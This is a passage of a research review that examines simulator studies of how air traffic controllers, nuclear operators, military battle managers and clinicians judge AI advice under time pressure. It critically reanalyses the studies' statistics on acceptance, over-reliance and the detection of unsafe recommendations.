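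Westin and colleagues suggest that controllers' inconsistency could explain the rejections in MUFASA, but it probably explains only some of them. Suppose a controller repeats their usual solution three times out of four, always accepts advice that matches what they want to do at that moment, and accepts two-thirds of other safe advice, as the trainees did. They would reject their own usual solution only about 8% of the time. Some of the remaining rejections may have occurred because some MUFASA replays were averages of several solutions, and so didn't always match something the controller had actually done.

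The instructions also affect how to interpret a rejection. In the follow-up, the researchers told participants that every advisory would solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, and encouraged them to look for something better. Rejecting an advisory under those instructions suggests a preference for another solution more than distrust.

### Does advice tailored to the controller work better?

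The MAHALO project used machine learning to follow up the idea of personalised advice. Westin and colleagues tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and excluded two because of errors, leaving 32. The 18 Italians had an average of 21 years' experience and the 14 Swedes about 17.

Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they came back to supervise an AI that did the routine work and proposed a new heading when two aircraft were in conflict. The controller could accept the heading, adjust it or choose another solution. The Swedish version also had a button for rejecting the advice outright. The advice was one of three types:

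- Personal advice imitated the controller's own solutions.
- Group advice imitated the solutions of the controllers as a group.
- Optimised advice ignored the controllers' preferences and aimed to keep the aircraft apart with as small a detour as possible.

The researchers combined each type with three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, controllers saw only a line showing the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the highest added a written explanation that included the gap the advice aimed for. Every controller saw all nine combinations with each of two conflicts.

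Each controller had solved each conflict only six times, which was too little data to train a separate model for each person, so the researchers constructed the personal models themselves from patterns they found in the solutions. The group model, by contrast, was a neural network that learned from hundreds of solutions.

| Site and conflict | Advice that controllers agreed with most | How controllers changed the proposed gap |
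|---|---|---|
| Italy, first | Optimised | Least for optimised (0.5 miles), more for group (1.5) and personal (1.6) |
| Italy, second | No clear favourite | No significant difference |
| Sweden, first | Personal and optimised | Least for personal (0.7 miles), more for group (1.5) and optimised (2.0) |
| Sweden, second | Personal and group | Most for optimised |

The type of advice clearly mattered, but the direction of the differences varied. The researchers took seven measures for each conflict at each site, and 16 of these 28 comparisons showed a significant difference, where chance alone would produce one or two. Some of those comparisons covered all nine combinations at once, so they don't isolate the type of advice. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, which fits the Swedish results much better than the Italian ones. For the first conflict,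 the Italians rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solution than the personal advice was. Either the personal models had failed to capture what these controllers preferred, or their preferences had since changed.

The "optimised" advice also differed between the two sites. In Italy, it came 20 seconds into the scenario and proposed a turn of about 15 degrees, which left a gap of roughly seven miles. In Sweden, it came after more than a minute and a half and aimed for a gap of more than ten miles. Late advice that aims for a wide gap requires a sharp turn, so the Swedish participants may have disliked that particular solution rather than optimised advice in general.

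### What did the explanations change?

Transparency had no significant overall effect in MAHALO, though controllers tended to respond less favourably to more transparent advice. Westin and colleagues sensibly suggest that controllers who see only a line may accept it as roughly right, whereas those who read that the advice aims for a gap of 7.7 miles can compare this with the gap they like to leave and change the advice.

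To check this, the researchers split the controllers at each site by whether their usual gap was close to or further from that of the optimised advice. For one of the Italian conflicts, when the advice came with the full explanation, controllers in the first group typically left the gap unchanged, while the others changed it by a median of 2.6 miles. This fits the hypothesis, but the groups had only seven or nine people. The analysis allowed for 84 comparisons, of which 11 were significant, and about four would be expected to be significant by chance. One of the 11 contradicted the hypothesis, because the controllers whose preferences were further from the advice agreed with it more.

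If the explanation is right, a fall in acceptance may mean that transparency worked by letting people see that the advice didn't suit them. A researcher who judged the displays by how much advice people accepted would have chosen the one that gave them the least information.

The ARTIMATION project compared three ways of presenting advice. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues recruited 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students who had nearly finished their training. (The paper's abstract swaps these two numbers.) The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and modifies candidate solutions and mostly keeps the best. The algorithm scored each set of flight paths by how long any conflict lasted, how far the aircraft flew and how many instructions the controller would have to give.

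The "black box" display showed only the solution and the instructions. A heat map added green areas where each aircraft could safely go and red areas where it could not. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, with an alternative and the latest point at which the controller could still act.

Participants found the black box display significantly more acceptable than the heat map or the storyboard. All 11 experts preferred it in the interviews, mainly because they could decide faster with it. Six of the students wanted to use the black box in future, three the heat map and one the storyboard. Students trusted the advice more than experts did, but trust did not differ significantly between displays. Experts tended to compare the AI's solution with their own and assume theirs was better, whereas students were more inclined to doubt their own when the AI's differed.

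Hurter and colleagues recommend against giving explanations when controllers have to decide quickly. Their experiment barely tested this recommendation, though it may be sound. Participants watched a 45-second video of the traffic, studied the advice for 30 to 60 seconds, then drew their own solution and filled in a questionnaire. They had to wait the full 30 seconds even if they had already decided, and they had no other aircraft to manage. The paper reports what participants thought of the displays, but not how good their solutions were. The recommendation therefore rests mostly on controllers' opinions of how the displays would work on the job.

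In the questionnaire results, the average rating for wanting to use the black box is 3.22 out of 5, but 21 whole-number ratings can't produce that average. The nearest possible values are 3.19 and 3.24. Almost all of the printed averages are possible with nine or 18 people, so some answers may be missing, or the tables may cover only part of the group.

### What did the brain recordings show?

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, analysed brain recordings from the same 21 people, comparing only the black box and the heat map. Theta waves at the front of the head tend to get stronger with mental effort, while alpha waves further back tend to get weaker, so the researchers measured workload by dividing theta strength by alpha strength.

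This measure was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034), by about the same amount for experts and students. But the choice of display accounted for less than 2% of the variation, and differences between people accounted for most of it. A lower value could mean that the heat map made the solution easier to understand, as Cartocci and colleagues conclude, or that people engaged with it less. Measuring how well people understood the conflict would help to show which explanation is right.

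The reanalysis and the original paper report opposite preferences among participants. Cartocci and colleagues report that participants were more willing to use the heat map (p = 0.048), whereas Hurter and colleagues report that participants found the black box more acceptable (p = 0.033). Both results come from the same two questions, which asked whether people liked the interface and wanted to use it in future. The papers may have selected different scenarios, but that would not easily reverse the result. In Cartocci and colleagues' own summary of the interviews, the experts also favoured the black box and worried that the heat map would hide information on the radar. Until somebody resolves the contradiction, the project provides little support for either display.

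Explanations may still be useful at times. Cartocci and colleagues cite research in which controllers valued explanations mainly when they had to document a decision or when the AI disagreed with them. A display could show only the solution at first and give the explanation on request. Several ARTIMATION participants asked for tools they could call up when needed.

The JARVIS project has tested a digital assistant for air traffic controllers in France. According to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*, eight licensed en-route controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, worked over three days with a tool that only detected conflicts, with that tool plus advice from an AI that had learned from controllers' decisions, and with the tool plus advice from a method based on expert judgement.

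Including expert-based advice is a strength of the design because it can show whether machine learning adds anything. But eight people is a very small sample. If seven did better with the AI and one did worse, a simple test that counts only who improved would give a p-value of 0.07. The organisers said it was too early to release results.

### Why is a nuclear control room different?

Nuclear plant operators usually have more time to respond than air traffic controllers do when aircraft are converging, but Three Mile Island showed that operators can still misunderstand the problem. Operators also work in crews and follow written procedures, so several people may have to agree with an AI's advice, and if it contradicts the procedure, the crew has to decide which to follow.

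One demanding task is controlling a steam generator, in which hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. When the turbine draws more steam, the pressure falls and the bubbles in the water expand, so the water level rises at first even though the generator is losing water. An operator who responds to the rise by cutting the water supply makes the shortage worse.

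Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, used a simulated steam-generator task to compare ways of dividing work between operator and machine. They defined degrees of automation by what the machine does at each step of a "decision ladder", a model of the process from noticing that something needs attention to acting on it. Two of the more automated designs had the best combined results: "consensual operation", in which the operator presumably agrees to the machine's actions, and "high automation".

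The result suggests that an operator can keep some control over the machine's actions without a large loss of performance. Approvals take time, which a crew that approves a few actions an hour can easily spare, but a controller with 20 aircraft might not be able to. NuHF-Claw, the proposed assistant that requires approval when risk is high, therefore suits a slow plant better than a busy radar room.

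Testing how real crews respond to AI advice requires a research simulator such as HAMMLAB at Halden. Professional operators there run a simulated pressurised-water reactor from workstations and large overview screens, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The work it describes covers operators' decisions, new control room technology and displays, and includes no findings on AI advice. Researchers could use HAMMLAB to give every crew the same wrong advice at the same moment. Such experiments would need many operators. Members of a crew influence one another, so 30 operators in crews of three provide only ten independent results.

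### Can plant staff trust a chatbot?

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory are studying a different use of AI, in which staff ask a language model about the plant's condition instead of gathering readings and reports themselves. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) discusses adding a chatbot to VIPER, a tool that helps engineers find faults and plan maintenance. Much of this work doesn't have to be done within seconds, but a wrong answer could still send someone looking for the wrong fault.

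The researchers reviewed 41 papers and grouped them by four factors that affect trust. Twenty-one covered the trustworthiness of the system, nine its performance, five the operator's skill and six perceived risk. These counts measure how often each factor was studied, not how much it matters. The findings on risk conflict, as people relied on automation more in some high-risk situations and less in others. None of the studies examined risk in a nuclear plant that used a language model.

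Yamani and colleagues also propose representing a model's characteristics as the sum of its scores on six attributes, including truthfulness, safety and privacy. They note that researchers still need to work out how much weight each attribute deserves. The weights are essential because a plain sum lets a high score on one attribute make up for a low score on an unrelated one. A chatbot that scores 0.9 on five attributes but 0.2 on truthfulness would total 4.7, and so look more trustworthy than one that scores 0.75 on all six, which would total 4.5. Most operators would surely prefer the second chatbot.

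The team has begun experiments on whether colour-coding the chatbot's confidence changes people's behaviour, trust and eye movements, and plans to compare students with the laboratory's employees. As of June 2025, it had no results to report. Colour might help, as the one-word confidence label did in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment. It could also do harm, because an operator who sees green for high confidence may skip a check that would have caught a mistake. To test for that harm, the experiments would need to include wrong answers that the chatbot marks as certain.

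### What happens when the machine offers thousands of options?

The US Air Force has tested AI advice on a much larger scale in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. The participants were mostly battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from a control room. In each two-week sprint, software teams worked alongside them to build tools for one type of decision, then compared the results of people using the tools with those of people working without them.

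In the first sprint, in April 2025, crews had to decide which actions were possible, permitted and desirable, such as whether to attack a target or resupply a unit. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time fell to a seventh when crews had the tools. The machines produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors on par with those of humans. The crews always worked without the tools first, then with them on similar scenarios, so some of the improvement may come from practice, though practice alone is unlikely to make people seven times faster.

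In the second sprint, in July, the tools matched weapons to targets. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, they made recommendations in less than ten seconds and were about as accurate as humans. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the programme, gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The algorithm produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes, but not all of the algorithm's options would have worked. For example, a tool might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. Claude expected that a person would need to check the options for the foreseeable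 future.

In the third sprint, in September, human planners and the tools produced whole courses of action, which could combine aircraft, refuelling, cyber operations and other support. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%.

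This result compares the best tool with the general performance of people who were working outside their normal role. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, explained that most participants had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, electronic warfare and other unfamiliar matters. Participants had about 20 pages to read beforehand and an hour to solve the problems, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. They also used unclassified approximations of the data they normally work with. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written briefing into a form its software could use.

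The machine was still fast and accurate, and staff could prepare data in the same way before an actual operation. But the 48% is a poor estimate of how planners perform on familiar problems. A fuller comparison would include the scores of the other tools and of the best human crew.

### Who checks six thousand options?

In the second sprint, a tool produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in one hour, an average of 300 per problem. A crew that spent 10 seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to review them all. In practice, people would look at a few options near the top of the list, so much of the decision would depend on how the software ranked them.

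The quality of the checking matters most when the tool is mediocre. Suppose 70% of a tool's options are valid, as was initially the case with one tool in the second sprint. If an officer accepts 90% of the valid options and catches 80% of the invalid ones, about 9% of the options they accept will still be invalid. If time pressure means they catch only 40%, that rises to 22%. With a tool that is right 97% of the time, the same decline in checking raises the figure from under 1% to about 2%. (The catch rates are invented.)

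The published results cover the speed of the decisions and the number and validity of the options, but not how often officers chose an invalid option or rejected a valid one. The 97% describes the machine's output before any person had chosen from it. The evidence of trust consists of comments such as that of First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic and, Henley reports, came to see some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions". That reasonably describes a useful first draft, but it doesn't show whether Nguyen could identify what was wrong or missing.

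The Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing measured workload and teamwork in the second sprint, and the programme has continued to study them. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a later sprint in which a Space Force officer led a joint crew. Elizabeth Frost, who leads the work at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that a well-designed team of people and machines could free up an operator's mental resources. The announcement gives no workload figures to support this. Even with such figures, a lighter workload could mean either that the tools had made checking easier or that people were checking less.

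### What counts as time pressure, and what does acceptance measure?

| Setting | Why time runs out | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control | Aircraft converge within minutes | Acceptance of advice, agreement with it and changes to it |
| Nuclear plants | The plant's condition changes, sometimes within minutes but often over hours | Performance with different degrees of automation |
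| Battle management | An opponent may act first | Speed, number and validity of options |

The simulations reproduced these kinds of time pressure to different degrees. MAHALO ran five minutes of traffic at double speed, which halved the time for deciding. But each scenario contained only one conflict, the AI did the routine work, and controllers did not have to speak to pilots by radio. The simulation also paused after each response while they rated the advice. Controllers in the CODA workshops feared that an assistant would make them fall behind on other work, but in MAHALO, spending too long on an advisory did not have that effect. DASH was probably closer to real time pressure because it had a one-hour limit and deliberate stress, although the limit applied to a set of problems and not to each decision.

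Acceptance rates in the air traffic experiments reveal little about how well controllers judged the advice, because the researchers did not set out to include dangerous advisories. Controllers would have kept the aircraft apart whether they accepted every advisory or replaced them all with safe solutions of their own. The experienced controllers who accepted 19 of 20 advisories, some while disagreeing with them, might also have accepted a bad one, but the experiment did not test this. DASH, by contrast, scored the quality of the options but did not report how well people judged them.

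Personalised advice makes the gap more serious. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that advice can match a controller's style without being good, and that it may reproduce the controller's errors. If a controller's plans are unsafe in two conflicts out of 100, an AI that copies the controller perfectly would agree with both mistakes. An AI with the same error rate, but whose errors were independent of the controller's, would rarely make the same mistakes, so its disagreement would give the controller a reason to recheck the plan.

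That warning has a drawback. Conflicts have several good solutions, so the AI may disagree with a controller whose plan is safe. If the independent AI also proposed a different but equally safe solution in half of the remaining cases, the controller would face about 25 harmless disagreements for each one that exposed their mistake. ARTIMATION's participants complained that advice that differed from their own solution made them think twice and lose time. A system could reduce these interruptions by alerting controllers only when their plan is unsafe, but it would need to have the plan before they acted on it.

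## What have simulations of emergency and intensive care shown?

A team treating an injured child has to gather the facts while it works, unlike an air traffic controller, who can see every aircraft's position, height and speed on one display. At the hospital where Mastrianni and colleagues did most of their research, the ambulance crew reports first. Nurses then measure the vital signs, and a junior surgeon checks the airway, breathing, circulation and mental state before examining the child from head to toe. Any of these findings can change the treatment, and the team may have to decide whether the child needs brain surgery before a scan is available.

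An AI has to work with the same incomplete information as the team. A program that reads X-rays can finish before the doctor opens the image, but in an emergency the AI gets the facts when the team does, or later. Its early advice therefore rests on little information, but if it waits for more, the team may already have acted. Waiting can also be fatal. According to *Enhancing prehospital decision-making*, survival after a cardiac arrest outside hospital falls by about 10% for every minute without treatment.

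A surgeon and an emergency physician lead the trauma team together, so if only one of them accepts the AI's advice, they have a new disagreement to settle. Some clinicians in the trauma experiment worried that overriding a recommendation would make colleagues distrust them or expose them to a lawsuit.

The right treatment may remain unknown even after treatment. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, five specialists rated the 14 to 16 treatments available for each of six patients, though these ratings are only expert opinion. The study's 228 critical care physicians then chose among the treatments. Without AI, they picked a top-rated treatment in only 47.1% of decisions and chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per patient.

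### Did recommendations help trauma clinicians?

The 35 clinicians in the trauma experiment came from six American health organisations, and each saw 12 cases. In three cases, they had no AI. In another three, a display organised the facts as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal or worsening vital signs. In the remaining six, the same display added a risk estimate and two recommendations once the voice had finished. The reports lasted 73 to 108 seconds and the countdown allowed 30 seconds more, so participants had roughly two minutes per case.

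The researchers left out one participant's answers because of technical problems, and analysed 816 decisions by the other 34. This is how often participants were right, depending on when they settled on an answer:

| Support | Final answer given during the report | Final answer given after it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% |
| Organised information | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

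The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high when the AI gave both organised information and recommendations as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With this help, a clinician who is right half of the time unaided would be right 64% of the time. Organised information alone did not clearly improve the odds over no AI (odds ratio 1.26, interval 0.79 to 1.98). But the two AI conditions did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not establish that recommendations add anything to well-organised information. Participants took no longer to decide with either kind of help.

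The timing of the answers also casts doubt on whether the recommendations caused the improvement. In the cases with recommendations, participants gave about 80% of their final answers before any recommendation appeared. Those early answers were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% in the cases with organised information only, although the two displays were the same up to that point.

Part of that gap arises because answers corrected after a recommendation moved to the other column of the table. These corrections explain little of it, because participants changed only 16 answers from wrong to right and about five from right to wrong. The net gain is 11 decisions out of 408, or less than three percentage points. About 62% of all answers were already right when the recommendations appeared. Participants may have listened more carefully once they had learned to expect a second opinion, or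 the early difference may be chance.

These counts also show that clinicians usually kept their answers when the advice contradicted them, whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants changed only 15 of the 66 wrong answers they held when a correct recommendation appeared, and two of the 31 right answers they held when a wrong recommendation appeared.

The rate of over-reliance again depends on the definition. It is 48% if we count every final answer that matched a wrong recommendation (34 of 71), but 6% if we count only the right answers that participants abandoned.

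The countdown put less pressure on participants than its length suggests. In about half of all decisions, they gave a first answer after hearing the ambulance report and vital signs but before any examination findings, and they later changed only 11% of their first answers. Trauma clinicians learn to act on early signs, so they may have felt pressed for time even without a timer.

### Why did some clinicians ignore the recommendations?

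Afterwards, 18 participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. Several of the 18 said a conflicting recommendation had made them stop and reconsider. One emergency physician found this useful even when the AI was wrong.

Some who ignored the recommendations thought the advice lacked nuance, and others did not know how the system had learned to make it. One surgeon said that many of these decisions depend more on values than on data, and trusted colleagues because their training was familiar. A surgical resident expected contradicting an AI to be harder in real life, assuming it had learned from the best practice.

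Such objections are hard to anticipate. When the researchers surveyed 19 physicians at the main hospital while designing the display, 17 wanted it to show recommended treatments, but only three wanted information about how the model had been developed. In the experiment, participants gave the absence of that information as one reason for distrusting the recommendations.

Participants had fewer concerns about the organised information, which one resident described as fairly objective. But the display marked only whether each finding was normal, and did not list the findings the team had yet to collect. A screen of normal readings could therefore look misleadingly reassuring when nobody had examined the child's abdomen.

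### Did intensive care doctors stop unsafe advice?

In their mannequin simulation, Festor and colleagues collected 228 trials from 38 physicians, 152 with a safe AI recommendation and 76 with an unsafe one. The recommendation for the first patient was always safe, to establish some trust. After seeing each recommendation and deciding on a prescription, the physician said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its recommended doses automatically.

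| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Physician would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Physician asked for a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Physician would stop it or asked for an opinion | Not reported | 92% |
| Average change in the dose of the blood-pressure drug (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The paper's summary compares the 92% with the 29%, which makes the physicians look more discerning than they were, because only the first figure includes requests for help. The fair comparison is 83% with 29%, which gives a sensitivity (d′, from signal detection theory) of about 1.5. This is far above the 0.43 for the people in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, but the physicians had an easier task because the researchers had deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme.

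Counting a request for help as a success also assumes that the colleague would recognise the danger. Physicians with at least five years' intensive care experience would themselves have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, compared with 79% for their juniors, a difference that was not statistically significant. (The groups were roughly equal in size, so these figures average about 81%, but the reported overall figure is 83%. One of the figures may be wrong.) Juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of trials, compared with 28% for the more experienced physicians.

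Stopping 29% of safe recommendations could be a problem if unsafe ones are rare. If a real system gave unsafe advice one time in 50, and physicians stopped recommendations at the same rates as in the experiment, they would stop about 17 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. This might not harm patients, because "safe" only meant that the dose was not extreme, and a physician could have good reasons to prefer a different one, but it would take up time that the system was supposed to save.

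The physicians' answers also depended partly on what they knew about the AI. The researchers told them that it had performed well on old records but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients. A hospital introducing an approved product would probably describe it more confidently, and its doctors might be less suspicious.

### Can doctors reject advice and still follow part of it?

Physicians changed their prescriptions in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's advice. After unsafe advice, they changed the dose of the blood-pressure drug by an average of 0.08 units. This was a large change, because physicians in the companion study, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, typically differed from the group's average dose by only 0.04 units before seeing any advice. The weight of advice, a measure of how far people move towards a recommendation, did not differ significantly between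 safe and unsafe doses.

A doctor could therefore refuse to let the AI give its dose and still move their own prescription towards that dose. We cannot tell from the averages how often this happened, because large changes by a few doctors would produce the same averages. Festor and colleagues report that the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for help.

The sepsis experiment with written cases examined partial acceptance more closely. Its treatments formed a grid, with the amount of fluid on one axis and the use of blood-pressure drugs on the other, so the researchers could see when a physician chose a plan one step from the AI's. Some physicians saw a single recommendation, some saw two or three options to consider, and others saw one to three options to avoid.

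Physicians given a single AI recommendation chose a top-rated treatment in 56.3% of decisions. Always following the AI would have led to a top-rated treatment in only 31.8%, because the researchers had chosen complex cases in which the model often performed poorly. When the AI's advice was poor, physicians chose a neighbouring plan, such as the recommended fluids with a different drug, in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without AI (p = 0.09). Neighbouring plans were much more likely to be top-rated than plans further from the recommendation.

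The researchers call this "advice adaptation" and suggest that a conflicting recommendation led physicians to think again. Their evidence that it improved care is weaker, because the 56.3% should be compared with the 47.1% that physicians achieved without AI, and that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Physicians also copied the AI's exact plan more often than they would have chosen it unaided (26.8% compared with 8.0%), and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice.

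Offering several options worked no better. Physicians chose a top-rated treatment 47.9% of the time with options to consider and 42.9% with options to avoid. Some found it frustrating to receive opposing suggestions with similar confidence. The physicians had no deadline, and the extra reading would probably be a bigger problem for someone with only 30 seconds.

### Where did the doctors look?

Festor and colleagues got usable eye-tracking data from 19 of their 38 physicians. They counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Physicians made an average of 962 fixations on the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe, 37% more than the 704 they made when it was safe.

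The screen also showed four kinds of explanation:

- how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives
- how it expected the dose to affect short-term mortality
- the five patient measurements that had most influenced the recommendation
- the three past cases that had most influenced the AI's training

Physicians did not look significantly more at these explanations when the advice was unsafe. They averaged 94 fixations for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, but 19 people were too few to detect a difference of this size, according to the companion study. Still, nearly all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. The physicians also did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient significantly more often after unsafe advice, which suggests that they were not searching for the cause of the error.

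The doctors may not have needed the explanation, because they had examined the patient only minutes earlier and an extreme dose can look wrong without further checking. The result is therefore weak evidence about subtler errors, which a doctor might catch only by comparing the explanation with the patient's condition.

Physicians nevertheless rated the explanations useful overall, with an average of 3.2 out of 4. Their ratings of the four kinds of explanation were unrelated to how much they looked at each. A hospital that chose displays by asking doctors which explanations helped could therefore end up with ones they rarely look at.

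### Could a nurse change the doctor's mind?

Each physician saw two unsafe recommendations, and for one of them the person playing the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's decision. Only two of the 38 physicians changed their minds. Both were junior and had intended to stop the unsafe advice, but then agreed to let it go ahead.

With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. The rate would probably also depend on who was speaking, since a researcher playing a nurse from a script has less influence over a junior doctor than the doctor's supervising consultant. The experiment still shows that a colleague can occasionally undo a correct decision to overrule the AI, which researchers cannot observe when each participant works alone.

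### Comparing the two experiments

| | Trauma experiment | Intensive care experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Video on a computer | Mannequin, working monitor, paper chart and acted nurse |
| Time per case | Limit of roughly two minutes | No limit, about five and a half minutes on average |
| When advice appeared | After the report, when most participants had answered | After the physician's first prescription |
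| Type of wrong advice | Plausible mistakes in borderline cases | Extreme doses |
| Standard for judging decisions | Expert opinion on transfusion, actual treatment for brain surgery | Whether physicians would stop an unsafe dose |

The mistaken recommendations also differed in kind, so the deadline may not explain the different results. A recommendation to transfuse a child who might need it is much harder to recognise as wrong than a recommendation to give an extreme dose of a powerful drug. Isolating the effect of the deadline would require testing the same errors with and without one.

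Most clinicians in the first experiment, and all of them in the second, made their own decision before they saw the AI's. This probably limited over-reliance, since people in the laboratory copied fewer bad recommendations when they answered first. Neither clinical experiment shows what doctors would do if the AI's advice were on the screen from the moment the patient arrived.

### Has anyone combined realism, a deadline and wrong advice?

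No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have put clinicians in a realistic emergency with a strict time limit and AI advice that was deliberately wrong. Several studies combine some of these features.

In the largest study of nursing, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses used a simulated remote monitoring system to judge how likely patients were to need urgent care. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* reports that the AI's more accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, their performance fell by more than 100%, even though the accompanying data did not support its prediction.

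A fall of more than 100% is possible only on a scale that goes below zero, so the figure presumably means that participants rated the patients in less danger as more urgent. This result is more alarming than that of either experiment with experienced doctors. But most of the participants were undergraduates, and they were watching patients from a distance instead of treating them.

Errors are harder to plan when the AI is a language model, but researchers can wait for it to make its own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o listened and showed the doctor possible diagnoses in some consultations, and ran in the background without showing anything in the rest.

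Running the assistant in the background let the researchers estimate how often doctors would make the same mistakes as the AI without seeing its advice. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. Most of the agreement with wrong suggestions would therefore probably have happened without the advice. The difference of 17 percentage points is an estimate of over-reliance, but it is uncertain because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

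Overall, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three more often with the assistant (74.6% of the time) than without it (62.3%). Consultations with the assistant also took 10.7% longer, which matters more in a resuscitation room than in a family doctor's surgery. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, so an independent replication would be valuable.

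*Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* (Monzani, Barra and colleagues, 2026) is the chatbot study that most closely resembles a real emergency. Twelve specialists in childhood diabetes each led a team through a simulated case of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. They could consult a chatbot that combined the current treatment guidelines with GPT-4, a model that newer ones have long surpassed.

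On a scale from −3 to +3, the specialists gave the chatbot 1.4 for novelty but −1.2 for efficiency and −1.1 for dependability. They said they had to enter precise data, filter long answers and check the results at the busiest moments. A better model would not remove all of this work, because someone would still have to supply the right facts. For instance, the model could not detect that a damaged blood sample had produced a misleading potassium reading unless someone mentioned the damage.

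Monzani and colleagues conclude that the AI increased mental load, which fits these complaints. But no team worked without the chatbot, so they could not measure an increase. They also did not plant any wrong advice or report figures on treatment errors or delays. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* did include a comparison group in its trauma exercise with ChatGPT, and students' confidence rose more in the teams without the model.

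Cardiac arrest simulations are realistic and urgent. *Impact of an augmented reality-based decision support system* describes a randomised trial at children's hospitals in Calgary and Geneva, in which resuscitation teams used either an augmented-reality guide or a pocket card. The researchers measured how soon the teams gave adrenaline, how well they followed guidelines, and their workload, leadership and teamwork. These measures can show whether a guide helps a team act correctly and quickly, but not whether the team would notice a wrong instruction. The virtual-reality trainer for neck bleeding likewise gave only correct help, and the film of a crowded emergency department included interruptions but no AI.

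Reviews of the field find similar gaps. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 88 concerned diagnosis, often from images, 26 concerned treatment decisions, and 20 concerned screening or triage (sorting patients by urgency). *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, a 2025 review, notes a lack of empirical trials and recommends testing AI triage systems in simulation. *Enhancing prehospital decision-making* describes research on decision aids for ambulance crews as limited.

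Recruiting clinicians for physical simulations is difficult because they have to be at the hospital to take part, which is partly why Mastrianni and colleagues chose an online experiment. Simulations are also hard to control when the patient responds realistically to treatment. If a team makes four decisions in a row with three options each, the case can take 81 different courses, and two teams may soon be treating patients in quite different conditions. Festor and colleagues asked for only one round of prescribing per patient for this reason. Wrong advice is also hard to script for a patient whose condition changes, because a dose that is dangerous at the start may be right ten minutes later.

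## How far do simulator results hold in real work?

Simulations copy only some parts of a job, so whether their results hold in real work depends on which parts they copy. Physical fidelity is how closely the equipment and surroundings match the workplace in look, layout and feel. Functional fidelity is how closely the system behaves like the real one. For example, when a simulated pump stops, the right pressures should fall at the right speed. Psychological fidelity is how closely the task's mental demands match those of the real job, such as dividing attention or deciding with incomplete information.

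A simulator can look realistic without creating the mental demand that researchers want to study. The intensive care suite was realistic, but it gave physicians no deadline and no other patients, so it could reveal little about how doctors check advice when they are busy. The MATB looks nothing like an aircraft, yet keeping a target centred while a fuel tank drains splits a person's attention much as flying does. The MATB therefore has higher psychological fidelity than the suite for studying neglected checks.

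Detail in a simulator can also add demands that the real job does not have. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2026), in *Differences Between Hard Panel and Glass Top Simulator Ergonomics, Workload, and Usability*, compared two simulators of the same control room at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors and their operators. One had conventional panels with physical switches and dials. The other showed the same controls on touchscreens at 75% of their size. Six NRC instructors, in two crews of three, handled two emergencies on the physical panels and repeated them on the touchscreens the next day.

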